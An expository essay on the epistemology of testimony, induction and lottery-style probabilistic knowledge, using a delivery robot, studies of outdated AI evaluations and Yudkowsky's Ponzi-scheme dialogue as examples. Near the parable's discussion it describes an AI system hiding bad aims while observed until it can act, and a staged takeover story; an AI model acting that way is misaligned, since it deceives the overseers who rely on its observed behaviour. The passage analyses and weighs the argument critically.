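The example counts more strongly against a principle that many anti-reductionists hold, that a hearer can get knowledge from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge. Defenders of the principle reply that the scientists behind Stella's textbooks have the knowledge, even if Stella doesn't. This reply supports only a weaker principle, that someone earlier in the chain must have the knowledge but the speaker need not.

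Lackey concluded that whether testimony gives knowledge depends on the reliability of the speaker's statements, not on the state of the speaker's beliefs. She regards Stella as an unreliable believer who makes reliable statements, as Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* explains. The children are not just lucky, because Stella would have taught them something else if the evidence had pointed elsewhere. Lackey also requires the hearer to have enough positive reason that trusting the speaker is not irrational. This explains why the alien notebook doesn't give its reader knowledge, without requiring three-year-olds to check their parents' track records.

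Suppose the delivery robot's manufacturer has a press officer who privately doubts that the robot can climb stairs, but who accurately reads out the engineers' test results showing that it can. Reporters can learn from this that the robot climbs stairs. If the press officer had instead sincerely repeated a rumour that happened to be true, the reporters would have gained only a true belief.

### Results that no one person can check

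Stella's scientists may not have all the evidence either. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on how often a beam of light produced short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him how the work was done. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

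Hardwig describes the structure of such a result with five people and four propositions:

1. A knows that m.
2. B knows that n.
3. C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
4. D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
5. E knows that D knows that p.

If there is no other way to find out that p, and these people know one another's results only by relying on one another, then nobody has all the evidence for p. If it follows that nobody knows p, then much of modern science isn't knowledge. Hardwig offers two alternatives. Perhaps D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p. Or perhaps only the group knows p, and its members should say "we know" rather than "I know".

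Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers. Vicarious knowledge fits better with ordinary speech, since people who haven't seen the studies still say they know smoking causes cancer. It also suits reliabilists, who don't require believers to be able to defend their beliefs. Either way, the result counts as knowledge even though no one person has checked all of it.

### When only the developer can look

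Physicists at another laboratory could at least try to measure the same particles. But the robot's maker may be the only one who can examine an unreleased version, so outsiders would have to decide how far to trust the maker's word.

People judging a maker's claim about its robot can start with competence, since those who are good at building robots may be bad at testing them. Sincerity matters because the maker may know the truth and hide it. The speaker also needs access to the facts. A press officer may know them only through the engineers, and the engineers may know them only for last month's version. The maker's interest in the answer matters too, since a company gains when buyers believe that its robot climbs stairs and when regulators believe that it can't open a locked door. An admission that costs the company money is usually easier to believe. If the company would make the same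 statement whether or not it was true, the statement is not evidence.

Hardwig thought that laypeople can seldom judge an expert's reasons, but can sometimes refuse to defer if they suspect the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He said such suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments. Outside experts can't do this when only the developer has access to the system. A roboticist who can't examine a robot has to take the maker's word much as a layperson would, despite having the training to test it.

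An obvious remedy is to let somebody else test the robot. Hardwig would say that people who check one expert by asking another are still relying on experts. But a second opinion can make that reliance much safer. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a buyer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the robot can climb stairs. The maker has a 95 percent chance of claiming that it can if this is true, and a 40 percent chance if it is false. The maker's claim therefore raises the odds to 95 to 40, a probability of about 70 percent.

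Next, an outside tester tries the robot on several staircases. The tester has a 90 percent chance of reporting success if the robot can climb stairs and a 5 percent chance if it can't, regardless of what the maker said. A report of success multiplies the odds that the robot can climb stairs by 18, which raises the probability to about 98 percent. If the tester had only repeated the maker's figures, the probability would have stayed at 70 percent.

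So the value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is. A tester who can choose the test staircases and publish unfavorable results adds more than one who needs the maker's permission for both. A report that the robot failed is stronger evidence if the tester tried hard to get it to succeed. If the outside tester and the maker disagree, the buyer may have to suspend judgment, as Hardwig advises when experts are divided.

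### How true reports go out of date

Bugg expected that within three years another group would find a considerably better way to measure the particles' lifespan, and that within five the paper would no longer be of general interest. The particles would not change in that time, whereas a robot can change overnight when its maker updates its software.

Suppose a careful tester reports in March that the robot can't climb stairs, and someone reads the report in October. The report supports the claim that the robot couldn't climb stairs in March, but the reader will probably conclude that it can't in October. That inference assumes that nothing important has changed since March. If an update has given the robot the ability, the reader's belief is false. If there have been three updates and none happened to help, the belief is true, but perhaps only by luck.

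This happens often in research on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers 18,574 papers, selected from 112,303 candidates in a database of academic publications. The papers date from January 2022 to April 2026 and tested such models on practical tasks in fields including medicine, law and education. The study compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the test took place. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

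The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models that are one major version and one product tier apart. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain, mainly because most papers don't say when the test took place. Among those whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could examine, only 18.4 percent did. For the others, they assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a delay of a full year lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming none raises it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.52, but these papers may not be typical, since medical papers state the date far more often than papers on coding. Gringras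 and Salahshoor also had to interpret "ChatGPT" in papers that named no version, and generally took it to mean the old GPT-3.5. The gap remained, and grew over time, under every delay they tried.

Medical research shows a similar trend on a different measure. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026.

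Randomized trials, usually considered the strongest kind of medical evidence, were further behind. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, and half the trials that named a model did not specify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But there were only 22 such trials, and a slow trial may have started with a model current at the time.

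Readers can also mistake which system a report is about. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts (95 percent confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9) state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. They imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without web search or other tools. Its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either one cannot tell that the evidence concerns one small model.

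Gringras and Salahshoor note that a conclusion based on tests of an outdated model can still be true, and they did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best available, but found no evidence of this. A newer model might also fail at clinical diagnosis, but a doctor who believes this because the older model failed is drawing a conclusion about a system that the original researchers never tested.

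## How can past observations support a claim about unobserved cases?

A doctor who judges a newer AI model by an older one is using induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People rely on it whenever they expect bread to nourish them or ice to melt in the heat. Under the weak requirement, most knowledge of unobserved facts depends on induction.

### Hume's argument

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume asked what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from past observations. He divided the objects of human reasoning into relations of ideas, such as the truths of arithmetic, and matters of fact. Thinking alone can establish relations of ideas but not matters of fact, because the opposite of a matter of fact is always conceivable. For example, a person can say without contradiction that the sun will not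 rise tomorrow.

People reason about causes and effects to go beyond what they see and remember. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. But people can learn what causes what only from experience. Hume says that even with perfect reason, Adam could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him.

Hume's main example is bread. People have found that bread of a certain appearance nourished them, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. These are different claims, and Hume asks how anyone gets from the first to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

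1. The inference from past loaves to the next one assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. An argument for that assumption must use either reason alone or experience.
3. Reason alone can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. There is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes, so reason alone can't establish the assumption.
5. Every argument from experience already makes the assumption, so using one to support it would be circular.
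6. So there is no good argument for the assumption, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.
7. If no chain of reasoning supports an inference, it is not justified.
8. So the inference about the next loaf is not justified.

Step 5 rules out justifying induction by its past success, because the question is whether the past is a guide to anything else.

Hume wrote that he was quite satisfied "as an agent" with inferring unobserved cases from observed ones, but as a philosopher he wanted to know what the inference rested on. His answer was habit. A child who has burned a finger in a candle flame avoids candles without knowing any argument about the uniformity of nature. Most readers have taken Hume to be a sceptic about induction, but some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, think he was only describing how the mind works, not arguing that induction is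 unjustified.

The sceptical argument applies equally to every inductive inference, so anyone who uses it to dismiss a forecast that machines will change must also stop expecting them to stay the same.

### Green and grue

Someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past still has to say in which respects. A 39-year-old has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one.

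In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem harder to avoid by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Let the time be the start of 2030. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. The same evidence therefore fits two generalizations:

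- All emeralds are green, so one first observed in 2031 will be green.
- All emeralds are grue, so one first observed in 2031 will be blue.

Something is "grue" if it is examined before 2030 and green, or not examined before then and blue. Examining more emeralds before 2030 won't help us choose between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", because each new green one fits both. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would have to mention a date to define "green".

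The delivery robot raises the same problem without any invented words. Suppose it has climbed forty staircases, none with more than twenty steps. Its record fits both the claim that it can climb any staircase and the claim that its battery gives out after twenty-five steps. Climbing another forty staircases of twenty steps or fewer would not show which claim is true.

### Norton's local facts

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that philosophers have failed to find the general rule behind good inductions because there isn't one. He compares two inferences that have the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The first inference is so secure that chemistry textbooks rely on it, but the second is weak.

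The difference comes from chemistry, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton says "generally" because a few elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. He calls the fact that justifies an induction its material postulate. On this view, people are right to expect green emeralds because of what they know about minerals, whose colour doesn't depend on when someone first looks at them.

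This also helps answer Hume's question of how a hundred similar cases could support a conclusion that one of them could not. If Norton is right, the number of cases needed depends on the subject. One pure sample of bismuth may be enough, but a hundred candles from the same shop would provide little evidence about wax in general.

Learning the relevant facts can also change what people can conclude from a failure. For centuries, people failed to turn lead into gold without knowing whether they lacked the right method or the task was impossible. Once chemists knew that lead and gold were elements, they could conclude that no chemical method would work. They had no such reason to think that making organic matter from inorganic matter was impossible, however many attempts had failed.

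Hume would ask how anyone knows that samples of an element are alike. Norton answers that other inductions support this claim, and that further facts license those inductions. He accepts that this starts a regress, but says that tracing it back is the ordinary work of giving reasons in science. The regress might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience, though Norton admits that how it ends is an open question. A sceptic can object that every fact that licenses an induction already covers unobserved cases.

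Daniel Steel (2005) objects in *The Facts of the Matter* that the main disputes between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of inquiry, which facts about bismuth can't settle. For example, two chemists might agree on all the facts but disagree about how many samples to test, because one cares more about avoiding mistakes and the other about making discoveries. Other critics doubt that Norton can avoid general rules entirely.

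### Explanation, probability and reliability

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster answer Hume with inference to the best explanation. If a coin keeps landing heads, bias explains the run better than chance does, and a biased coin will probably keep landing heads. They argue that a law of nature is similarly the best explanation of why a pattern has held so far. But a law that held only until today would fit the same observations. Foster replies that such a law would be more mysterious than one without a time limit. That seems right, but a sceptic will ask why the less mysterious law is more likely to be true.

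Bayesians assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in. The standard example is an urn containing an unknown proportion of white balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, and n of the first N draws were white, then the probability that the next ball will be white is

(n + 1) / (N + 2).

After 90 white balls in 100 draws, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, that the next ball will be white. After 100 in 100, the probability is about 0.99. The calculation is pure mathematics, but applying it elsewhere depends on assumptions about the world. One is that the order of the draws makes no difference, which is a precise version of Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. The starting probabilities also matter. Someone who started out nearly certain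 that emeralds were grue would still expect later ones to be blue, even after seeing many green ones.

Bayesian updating shows how to reason from assumptions and evidence together, but it can't supply the assumptions. Starting with no opinion doesn't remove the need for them. By the no-free-lunch theorems, if every possible sequence of future events is equally probable, no learning method can be expected to do better than random guessing.

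Reliabilists deny that people must prove induction reliable before using it. If induction usually leads from true premises to true conclusions, then people who use it can have justified beliefs about unobserved cases, even though they can't answer Hume's challenge to induction. James Van Cleve and David Papineau argue that people may even infer that induction is reliable from the success of most inductive inferences so far. This argument uses induction to defend induction, but its conclusion isn't one of its premises.

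A person who always expected patterns to reverse could defend that policy with a similar argument. The policy has nearly always failed, so by its own logic it is due to succeed. Papineau accepts that his argument won't persuade such a person, or a sceptic. He regards it as a check that people's beliefs about induction are consistent. *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited* argues that induction is reliable because the world contains natural kinds whose members share essential properties, as samples of bismuth do.

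None of these responses is generally accepted. Reliabilism explains how people could know about unobserved cases without first refuting Hume, but they would still have to work out which inductions are reliable.

### The investment scheme

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) argues against a quick way of settling how past observations can support a claim about unobserved cases. Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and argues that machines much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, but most of the dialogue is about an investment fund run by a man called Bernie Bankman.

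A spokesperson for the fund points out that past investors received 144 percent of their money after two years, or 20 percent growth a year. He says that it is purely empirical to expect the same for the next investors, and that anyone who expects something else must be relying on elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives.

An Epistemologist replies that the Spokesperson has a theory too. People have observed that past investors received 144 percent, at least those who withdrew their money. They have not observed that the next investors will receive it, or that the next investors will receive it if past ones did. The payouts fit two theories about something hidden. Bankman might be an honest and brilliant investor, or he might be running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money so that the payouts attract more people.

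The rule for updating odds shows how much the payouts are worth:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if honest ÷ chance of the evidence if fraudulent).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an investor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the fund is honest, because steady returns of 20 percent a year are extremely hard to achieve. An honest fund this successful would have made all the past payouts, and so would a young Ponzi scheme with plenty of new money coming in. If the chance of those payouts is 100 percent in both cases, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4 however many satisfied customers the Spokesperson presents.

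Now suppose an independent auditor asks the fund's bank whether the money is there. An honest fund has a 95 percent chance of passing this check, and a fraudulent one has a 5 percent chance. If the fund passes, the odds that it is honest rise to 19 to 4, a probability of about 83 percent. If it fails, the odds fall to 1 to 76, or about 1 percent.

After 100 payouts out of 100, the urn formula puts the probability of the next one at 99 percent. The formula assumes that the order of payouts doesn't matter, but a Ponzi scheme is almost certain to pay at first and eventually stops. If an honest fund is sure to pay and a fraudulent one has a 50 percent chance of collapsing within the next two years, an investor who has seen no audit and gives the fund a 20 percent chance of being honest should put the probability of the next payout at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent.

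The past payouts are evidence of honesty if an honest fund was more likely than a fraud to make them. If frauds also had a 50 percent chance of collapsing in each earlier two-year period, a fraud would have a 1 in 8 chance of surviving three periods, while an honest fund would be certain to survive. The odds of honesty would then rise from 1:4 to 2:1. So a long record can be good evidence, depending on how soon frauds usually fail.

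The Spokesperson also complains that the fraud theory can't be refuted, since it doesn't say when the fund will collapse. The Epistemologist replies that the theory that a coin found in the street always lands heads is easier to refute than the theory that it is fair, but that this is no reason to believe the coin always lands heads.

Another character, a Scientist, still feels that expecting the same returns is somehow more empirical. The Epistemologist partly agrees. Expecting the mass of an electron to be the same next year is sensible because it has been the same in every measurement, and no other known evidence or theory suggests it will change. But people know much more about investment funds than one series of payouts.

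The Scientist then suggests extending a pattern only within the context in which people observed it. The Epistemologist replies that this doesn't settle what the context is. Someone could say that all past measurements of the electron took place before 2025 and so show nothing about later years. That cutoff is as artificial as the one in "grue", but explaining why requires some theory of the world.

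### Objections to the parable

Near the end, Yudkowsky applies the story to AI. Someone argues that future systems much smarter than people will treat people well because present systems mostly do. But a system with good aims would behave well, and so would one clever enough to hide bad aims until it could act on them. If both would behave equally well under observation, good behaviour doesn't help tell them apart.

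Some readers objected that the parable is rigged in favour of its author's forecasts, since everyone already knows what a Ponzi scheme is and the only opponent is a swindler. They said a real empiricist would look at all the evidence, including ordinary investment returns and the history of fraud, and would easily conclude that Bankman was a crook. This is a fair complaint about the Spokesperson, but it doesn't refute the Epistemologist, because someone still has to decide whether to compare Bankman's next payout with his earlier ones or with the payouts of other people who promised similar returns.

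One reviewer could find nobody who had argued like the Spokesperson in 2024. Another reader replied that people who dismiss a danger as "hypothetical" often make the same assumption without stating it, and cited *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues. The reviewer thought the essay made a better argument than that. Barnett and colleagues took the theory that AI systems have alien drives, which Yudkowsky defends in a later book, and derived the prediction that the systems' misbehaviour would look alien. They thought the misbehaviour mostly looked human, and counted this against the theory.

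The reviewer suggested two objections to their conclusion: an alien mind that wanted to persuade people would use human language, and some of the behaviour researchers have seen is quite strange. But the two sides would then at least be arguing about evidence on which their theories differ, which is what the audit provides for Bankman's fund.

Hume's admirers can object more generally that if Adam could not tell that water would drown him before he had any experience of it, nobody can work out by reasoning alone what a machine far smarter than people would do. Hume also warned, in his essay *Of Commerce*, against relying on long chains of consequences when making practical plans. Yudkowsky's story about AI has five stages, from systems too simple to plan against anyone to systems that act once they expect to win. If the first stage had an 80 percent chance of happening, and each later stage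 had an 80 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent.

The Humean objection is a good reason to distrust a detailed story told with confidence. It is a weaker reason to expect things to go well, because other routes might lead to the same disaster and nobody has experience of harmless machines of that kind either. The objection should therefore make both pessimists and optimists less certain.

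### Well-supported and speculative theories

In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was departing from its predicted orbit. They used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and they found Neptune. Norton uses the case to show how much a well-tested theory adds to an inference. Newton's theory had already succeeded with the Moon, the tides and comets. Similar reasoning about Mercury led astronomers to expect another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Good support made both inferences reasonable, but it could not guarantee that they were correct.

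The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. When a lamp is dark, changing the bulb is a severe test of the hypothesis that the bulb has burned out, since a new bulb rarely fixes any other fault. The bank's answer to the auditor is a severe test of Bankman's honesty, while his early payouts are not.

A theory about unobserved things is well supported when independent evidence backs the assumptions connecting those things to what people have observed, and when the theory has passed tests that its rivals would probably have failed. It is speculative when those assumptions have little support of their own, or when its rivals predict the same observations. A speculative theory may still be true. The theory that Bankman is a fraud has better support than any confident forecast about machines far smarter than people, because investigators have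 studied many frauds and know how they work, while people disagree about how far the behaviour of present systems is a guide to that of such machines.

Norton advises finding the fact that an induction depends on and investigating it. Suppose the delivery robot has climbed forty dry staircases indoors, and someone wants to know whether it could climb a wet stone one. Another forty indoor climbs would help little. If the only doubt is whether its feet grip wet stone, an engineer can measure that on a single slab.

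## Why do strong odds often seem to fall short of knowledge?

Even a good induction often supports only a high probability. Suppose a lottery ticket had one chance in ten million of winning. The draw has taken place, and the owner, who hasn't heard the result, correctly concludes from the odds that the ticket lost. The owner has a true belief with excellent support, yet most people hesitate to call it knowledge.

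That is puzzling, because people claim knowledge on weaker evidence all the time. People who read in the newspaper that the Broncos won seem to know it. But if newspapers misprinted, say, one score in 100,000, these readers would be a hundred times as likely to be wrong as the ticket owner.

Claims about capabilities often rest on evidence like the ticket owner's. If 99 percent of a manufacturer's delivery robots can climb stairs, one that a buyer has just unpacked very probably can, but the buyer may not know that it can.

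### From lotteries to parked cars

John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that people deny knowledge in lottery cases because all the tickets are alike. If someone could know that a given ticket lost, they could know the same about each of the others, which is absurd, since one of them won.

A related paradox concerns justified belief. Martin Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, describes a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner:

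1. Given the odds, the owner of ticket 5472 is justified in believing that it lost.
2. The evidence is the same for every ticket, so the owner is justified in believing of each one that it lost.
3. Deduction preserves justification, so the owner is justified in believing that every ticket lost.
4. But the owner knows that one ticket won.

Henry Kyburg and others rejected step 3 because small risks add up. The probability that two particular tickets both lost is 99.98 percent, but the probability that 5,000 particular tickets all lost is only 50 percent. Smith keeps step 3 and rejects step 1.

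The puzzle about knowledge survives even if step 3 is wrong, because it can arise from a single premise, as Jonathan Vogel and Hawthorne showed. In Vogel's example, a driver seems to know where their parked car is, but not that nobody has stolen it. Thieves steal some cars in any large city every day, and this driver has no better reason than other owners to think that their car is safe. Each parked car has a small chance of being stolen, much as each lottery ticket has a small chance of winning. In Hawthorne's example, a person on a modest income seems to know that they won't be able to afford a safari this year. It follows that they won't win a big lottery prize this year, but they don't seem to know that.

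If closure holds, the driver either knows that nobody has stolen the car or doesn't know where it is. If the driver knows that nobody has stolen it, it's hard to explain why the ticket owner doesn't know that the ticket lost. But if the driver doesn't know where the car is, people wouldn't know most of what they think they know about things out of sight. Nozick and Dretske deny closure, so they don't have to choose. Contextualists, such as Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose, say instead that the standard for using the word "know" rises once somebody brings up thieves or lotteries.

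### What people say about odds

These arguments all start from a judgment that philosophers took to be common. Friedman and Turri (2015), in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, tested whether people living in the United States share it. Each participant read one short story online about someone who forms a true belief, then chose whether that person "knows" it or "only believes" it.

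In the first experiment, some of the 138 participants read about Abigail, who sees a man with a lottery ticket and tells her son that the ticket is a loser. Others read that she sees a striped animal, in a zoo or a farmer's field, and says it is a real zebra, though her son suspects it is a painted mule.

These stories differ in more than the evidence, so in the next experiment 67 people read versions of a single story. Mary sees a dancing bear in the street and wonders whether it is a person in a costume. Depending on the version, she settles the question by considering the odds or by looking carefully. But Mary might have learned something new by looking, so in a third experiment all 155 participants read that Ellen had learned the same two things about a lottery: the mafia had rigged it, and outsiders had one chance in ten million of winning. She concludes that her ticket lost, in one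 version because of the odds and in the other because of the rigging.

The last two experiments compared evidence about a particular thing with evidence about its class. In one, 113 people read about Luigi, who has a device that reports a one in ten million chance that soil has a certain made-up property. The device either tests his own soil or lists the figure for the region. In the other, 365 people read about a spider plant, a French beret or an ancient bowl. The evidence made the conclusion 99 percent likely and concerned either that item or items of its kind.

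| Story | Participants | Said the person knows, from odds or class | Said the person knows, from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket or zebra | 138 | 11% (ticket) | 78% (zoo), 73% (farm) |
| Dancing bear | 67 | 42% | 74% (looking) |
| Rigged lottery | 155 | 14% | 35% (the rigging) |
| Luigi's soil | 113 | 27% | 48% (test of his soil) |
| Spider plant | 126 | 49% | 68% (test of the plant) |
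| Beret | 124 | 42% | 61% (test of the beret) |
| Ancient bowl | 115 | 52% | 46% (experts on that bowl) |

The bowl is the exception, and its small difference could easily be due to chance. Friedman and Turri suspect that the evidence was too vague, because the story didn't say how the experts reached their figure.

Participants often denied knowledge even though they thought the belief was reasonable. Of those who read about the lottery ticket, 83 percent said that Abigail was justified. They did not demand certainty either, since about 70 percent of those who read about the zebra accepted that it might have been a mule. *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries* (Turri and Friedman 2013), an earlier paper by the same researchers, makes this clearer. Only 20 percent said that Ellen knew her ticket had lost when she relied on odds of ten million to one, but 66 percent said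 that she knew when she relied on a newscast with a one in ten million chance of misreporting the number.

The effect of the rigging is less certain. In the 2013 paper, 14 percent of participants attributed knowledge when the mafia had rigged the lottery, and 27 percent did when Ellen calculated the odds of an ordinary one. This difference could also be due to chance. That experiment compared two lotteries, while the later experiment changed only Ellen's reason for her belief.

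Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017), in *Lottery judgments*, found the same general pattern. In their second survey, participants attributed knowledge in 19 percent of answers and called the belief justified in 90 percent. When the chance of winning fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>, the share who said the belief was justified rose from 82 to 97 percent, but the share who said the owner knew rose only from 14 to 17 percent, which could be random variation. Most people apparently agree with Vogel, who wrote that the ticket holder seems not to know however long the odds are.

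### Four explanations

Sensitivity fits the lottery and newspaper cases, but it can't be what separates the lottery from ordinary inference. If the ticket had won, the owner would still have believed that it lost, since the odds would have been the same. The newspaper reader's belief is sensitive, because the paper would have printed a different score if the Broncos had lost. But requiring sensitivity also rules out knowing that the ice in a glass left in the heat has melted, which is an ordinary inference.

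Safety, the requirement that a belief could not easily have been wrong, is a better explanation. Smith points out that a losing ticket would have won if a hand reaching into the barrel had just closed on it. A sports report, by contrast, is usually false only if the newspaper made a mistake. But safety doesn't fit all the survey answers. An outsider's ticket could not easily have won a lottery rigged by the mafia, yet only 35 percent of respondents said that Ellen knew hers had lost, even when she relied on the rigging.

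Smith proposes considering normal situations instead of nearby ones. Evidence E gives *normic support* to a claim P if P is true in all the most normal situations in which E is true. Someone who seems to see a red wall has normic support for believing that the wall is red, because an illusion would require something abnormal, such as a hidden red lamp. The odds don't give normic support to the belief that ticket 5472 lost, because it is just as normal for that ticket to win as for any other. *Justification, knowledge, and normality* (2020) puts the contrast in terms of explanation, which is needed when a reliable witness gives false testimony but not when a ticket wins a fair lottery.

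Whether the 99 percent figure gives the buyer normic support for believing that the robot in the box climbs stairs may depend on why some robots of that model can't. If they have a faulty motor, their failure calls for an explanation, and the buyer may have normic support. If the maker leaves the climbing gear out of one robot in every hundred, chosen at random, the buyer's robot is like a lottery ticket. The same distinction may explain why about half the participants accepted class statistics for the plant, the beret and the bowl, even though the odds were much weaker than a lottery's. A plant that lacks what 99 percent of its kind contain might seem abnormal.

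Smith thinks that a justified belief needs normic support, so he denies that the ticket owner is even justified. His view conflicts with the great majority of survey answers. In another of his arguments, the owner overhears a stranger say that ticket 5472 won. The owner should now believe this as readily as anything else the stranger says. If the odds had justified the opposite belief, Smith argues, the owner should have been more reluctant to believe the stranger.

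A probability calculation gives another explanation. Suppose strangers name the right ticket 99 percent of the time and otherwise name one of the other 9,999 at random. They will rarely name 5472 by mistake, so when one of them names it, the chance that it won rises from 0.01 percent to 99 percent. But if a stranger answers only yes or no when asked whether 5472 won, and is right 99 percent of the time, a yes raises the chance to only about 1 percent, because the long odds against the ticket outweigh the stranger's reliability. So a defender of the older view, that sufficiently probable beliefs are justified, doesn't have to accept Smith's conclusion. McGlynn's *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge* defends that view and applies it to lotteries.

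Normic support also has trouble with the preface paradox. Someone who writes a long book may have good grounds for each claim but admit in the preface that some are probably wrong. If each claim is true in all the most normal situations, all of them are true together in those situations, so the writer should believe that the book has no errors. *Justification, knowledge, and normality* counts such cases against Smith and suggests treating normality as a condition on knowledge instead. Justification would then depend on a belief's connection to knowledge, so the ticket owner's belief would still be unjustified, even though most people say it is justified.

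The fourth explanation is psychological. A base rate is how often something happens in a whole class of cases, and people tend to neglect base rates when they judge one member of the class. In a 1992 study by Gary Wells, people judged whether the Blue Bus Company was liable for a dog killed by a bus. Some learned that the company owned 80 percent of the town's buses. Others learned that an attendant had logged the bus as blue, and that such entries were right 80 percent of the time. Both groups thought it 80 percent likely that a blue bus was responsible, but only the second tended to hold the company liable.

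Turri (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, found a similar effect among 209 people. One group read that Janice had learned that 99 percent of all lottery tickets lose. Another read that an analysis of her own ticket's numbers made them 99 percent likely to lose. Participants rated their agreement that she knew her ticket was a loser on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.24 in the first group and 4.62 in the second. Both groups put the chance that it would lose at about 98 percent. In a fair lottery, Janice could learn nothing from an analysis of her numbers that she couldn't learn from the general figure. The participants seem to have responded to how the evidence was described, which is a reason to be cautious about basing a theory of knowledge on such answers.

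Habit may also play a part. The New York State lottery has advertised with the slogan "Hey, you never know." Turri and Friedman told 242 people about a serial number on a ten-dollar bill. When the number was almost certain not to win the lottery, 50 percent said that a character knew it wouldn't. When it was equally certain not to be Barack Obama's phone number, 63 percent said that she knew it wasn't.

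If the reluctance is only a bias, strong odds may give knowledge after all. Philosophers who accept this must still explain why the ticket owner can't deduce that every ticket lost. Friedman and Turri also mention a better reason for the reluctance, which is that people may think knowledge requires evidence caused by the fact itself. A test result depends on Luigi's soil in this way, but a regional average doesn't. However, that requirement would rule out knowing anything about the future. Turri doubts that any simple explanation will cover all the answers.

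### Knowing that something is probable

In *Epistemology Formalized*, Sarah Moss (2013) argues that a credence can itself be knowledge. Moss (2018) gives the example of a person whose 0.4 credence that it is raining is knowledge, just as a full belief can be. So the ticket owner might know that the ticket *probably* lost without knowing that it lost.

Smith allows something similar, since he thinks the owner can know that the ticket is 99.99 percent likely to have lost. That could be ordinary knowledge of a fact about the lottery. Moss makes a bolder claim, since traditionally only full belief could be knowledge. In Moss's view, to think that it is probably raining is just to be fairly confident of rain, with no further belief about a probability, and this confidence can be knowledge.

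Moss argues that probabilistic knowledge is factive, safe and sensitive, like other knowledge, and that it has its own Gettier cases. Suppose a weather station has crashed and shows a 40 percent chance of rain every day. On a day when a working station would also have shown 40 percent, someone who trusts the display has the right credence by luck, and so lacks knowledge. It is hard to explain what makes 40 percent the right credence, since either it is raining or it isn't.

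If Moss is right, "you can't know that" may be a fair reply to "this robot can climb stairs" but not to "this robot can probably climb stairs". The second claim still needs good evidence, so a buyer who makes it on a hunch doesn't know it.

### Saying it outright

The lottery also supplies a well-known argument about what people may say. According to the knowledge norm of assertion, a person should assert something only if they know it. Timothy Williamson defended the norm in 2000 with a case in which a speaker tells someone "Your ticket did not win", relying only on the odds:

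1. The owner can reasonably resent this on finding out that the speaker had not heard the result.
2. Adding tickets to the lottery raises the probability as close to certainty as anyone likes, but the owner can still resent it.
3. So a high probability is not enough to make an assertion proper.
4. What the speaker lacked seems to be knowledge.

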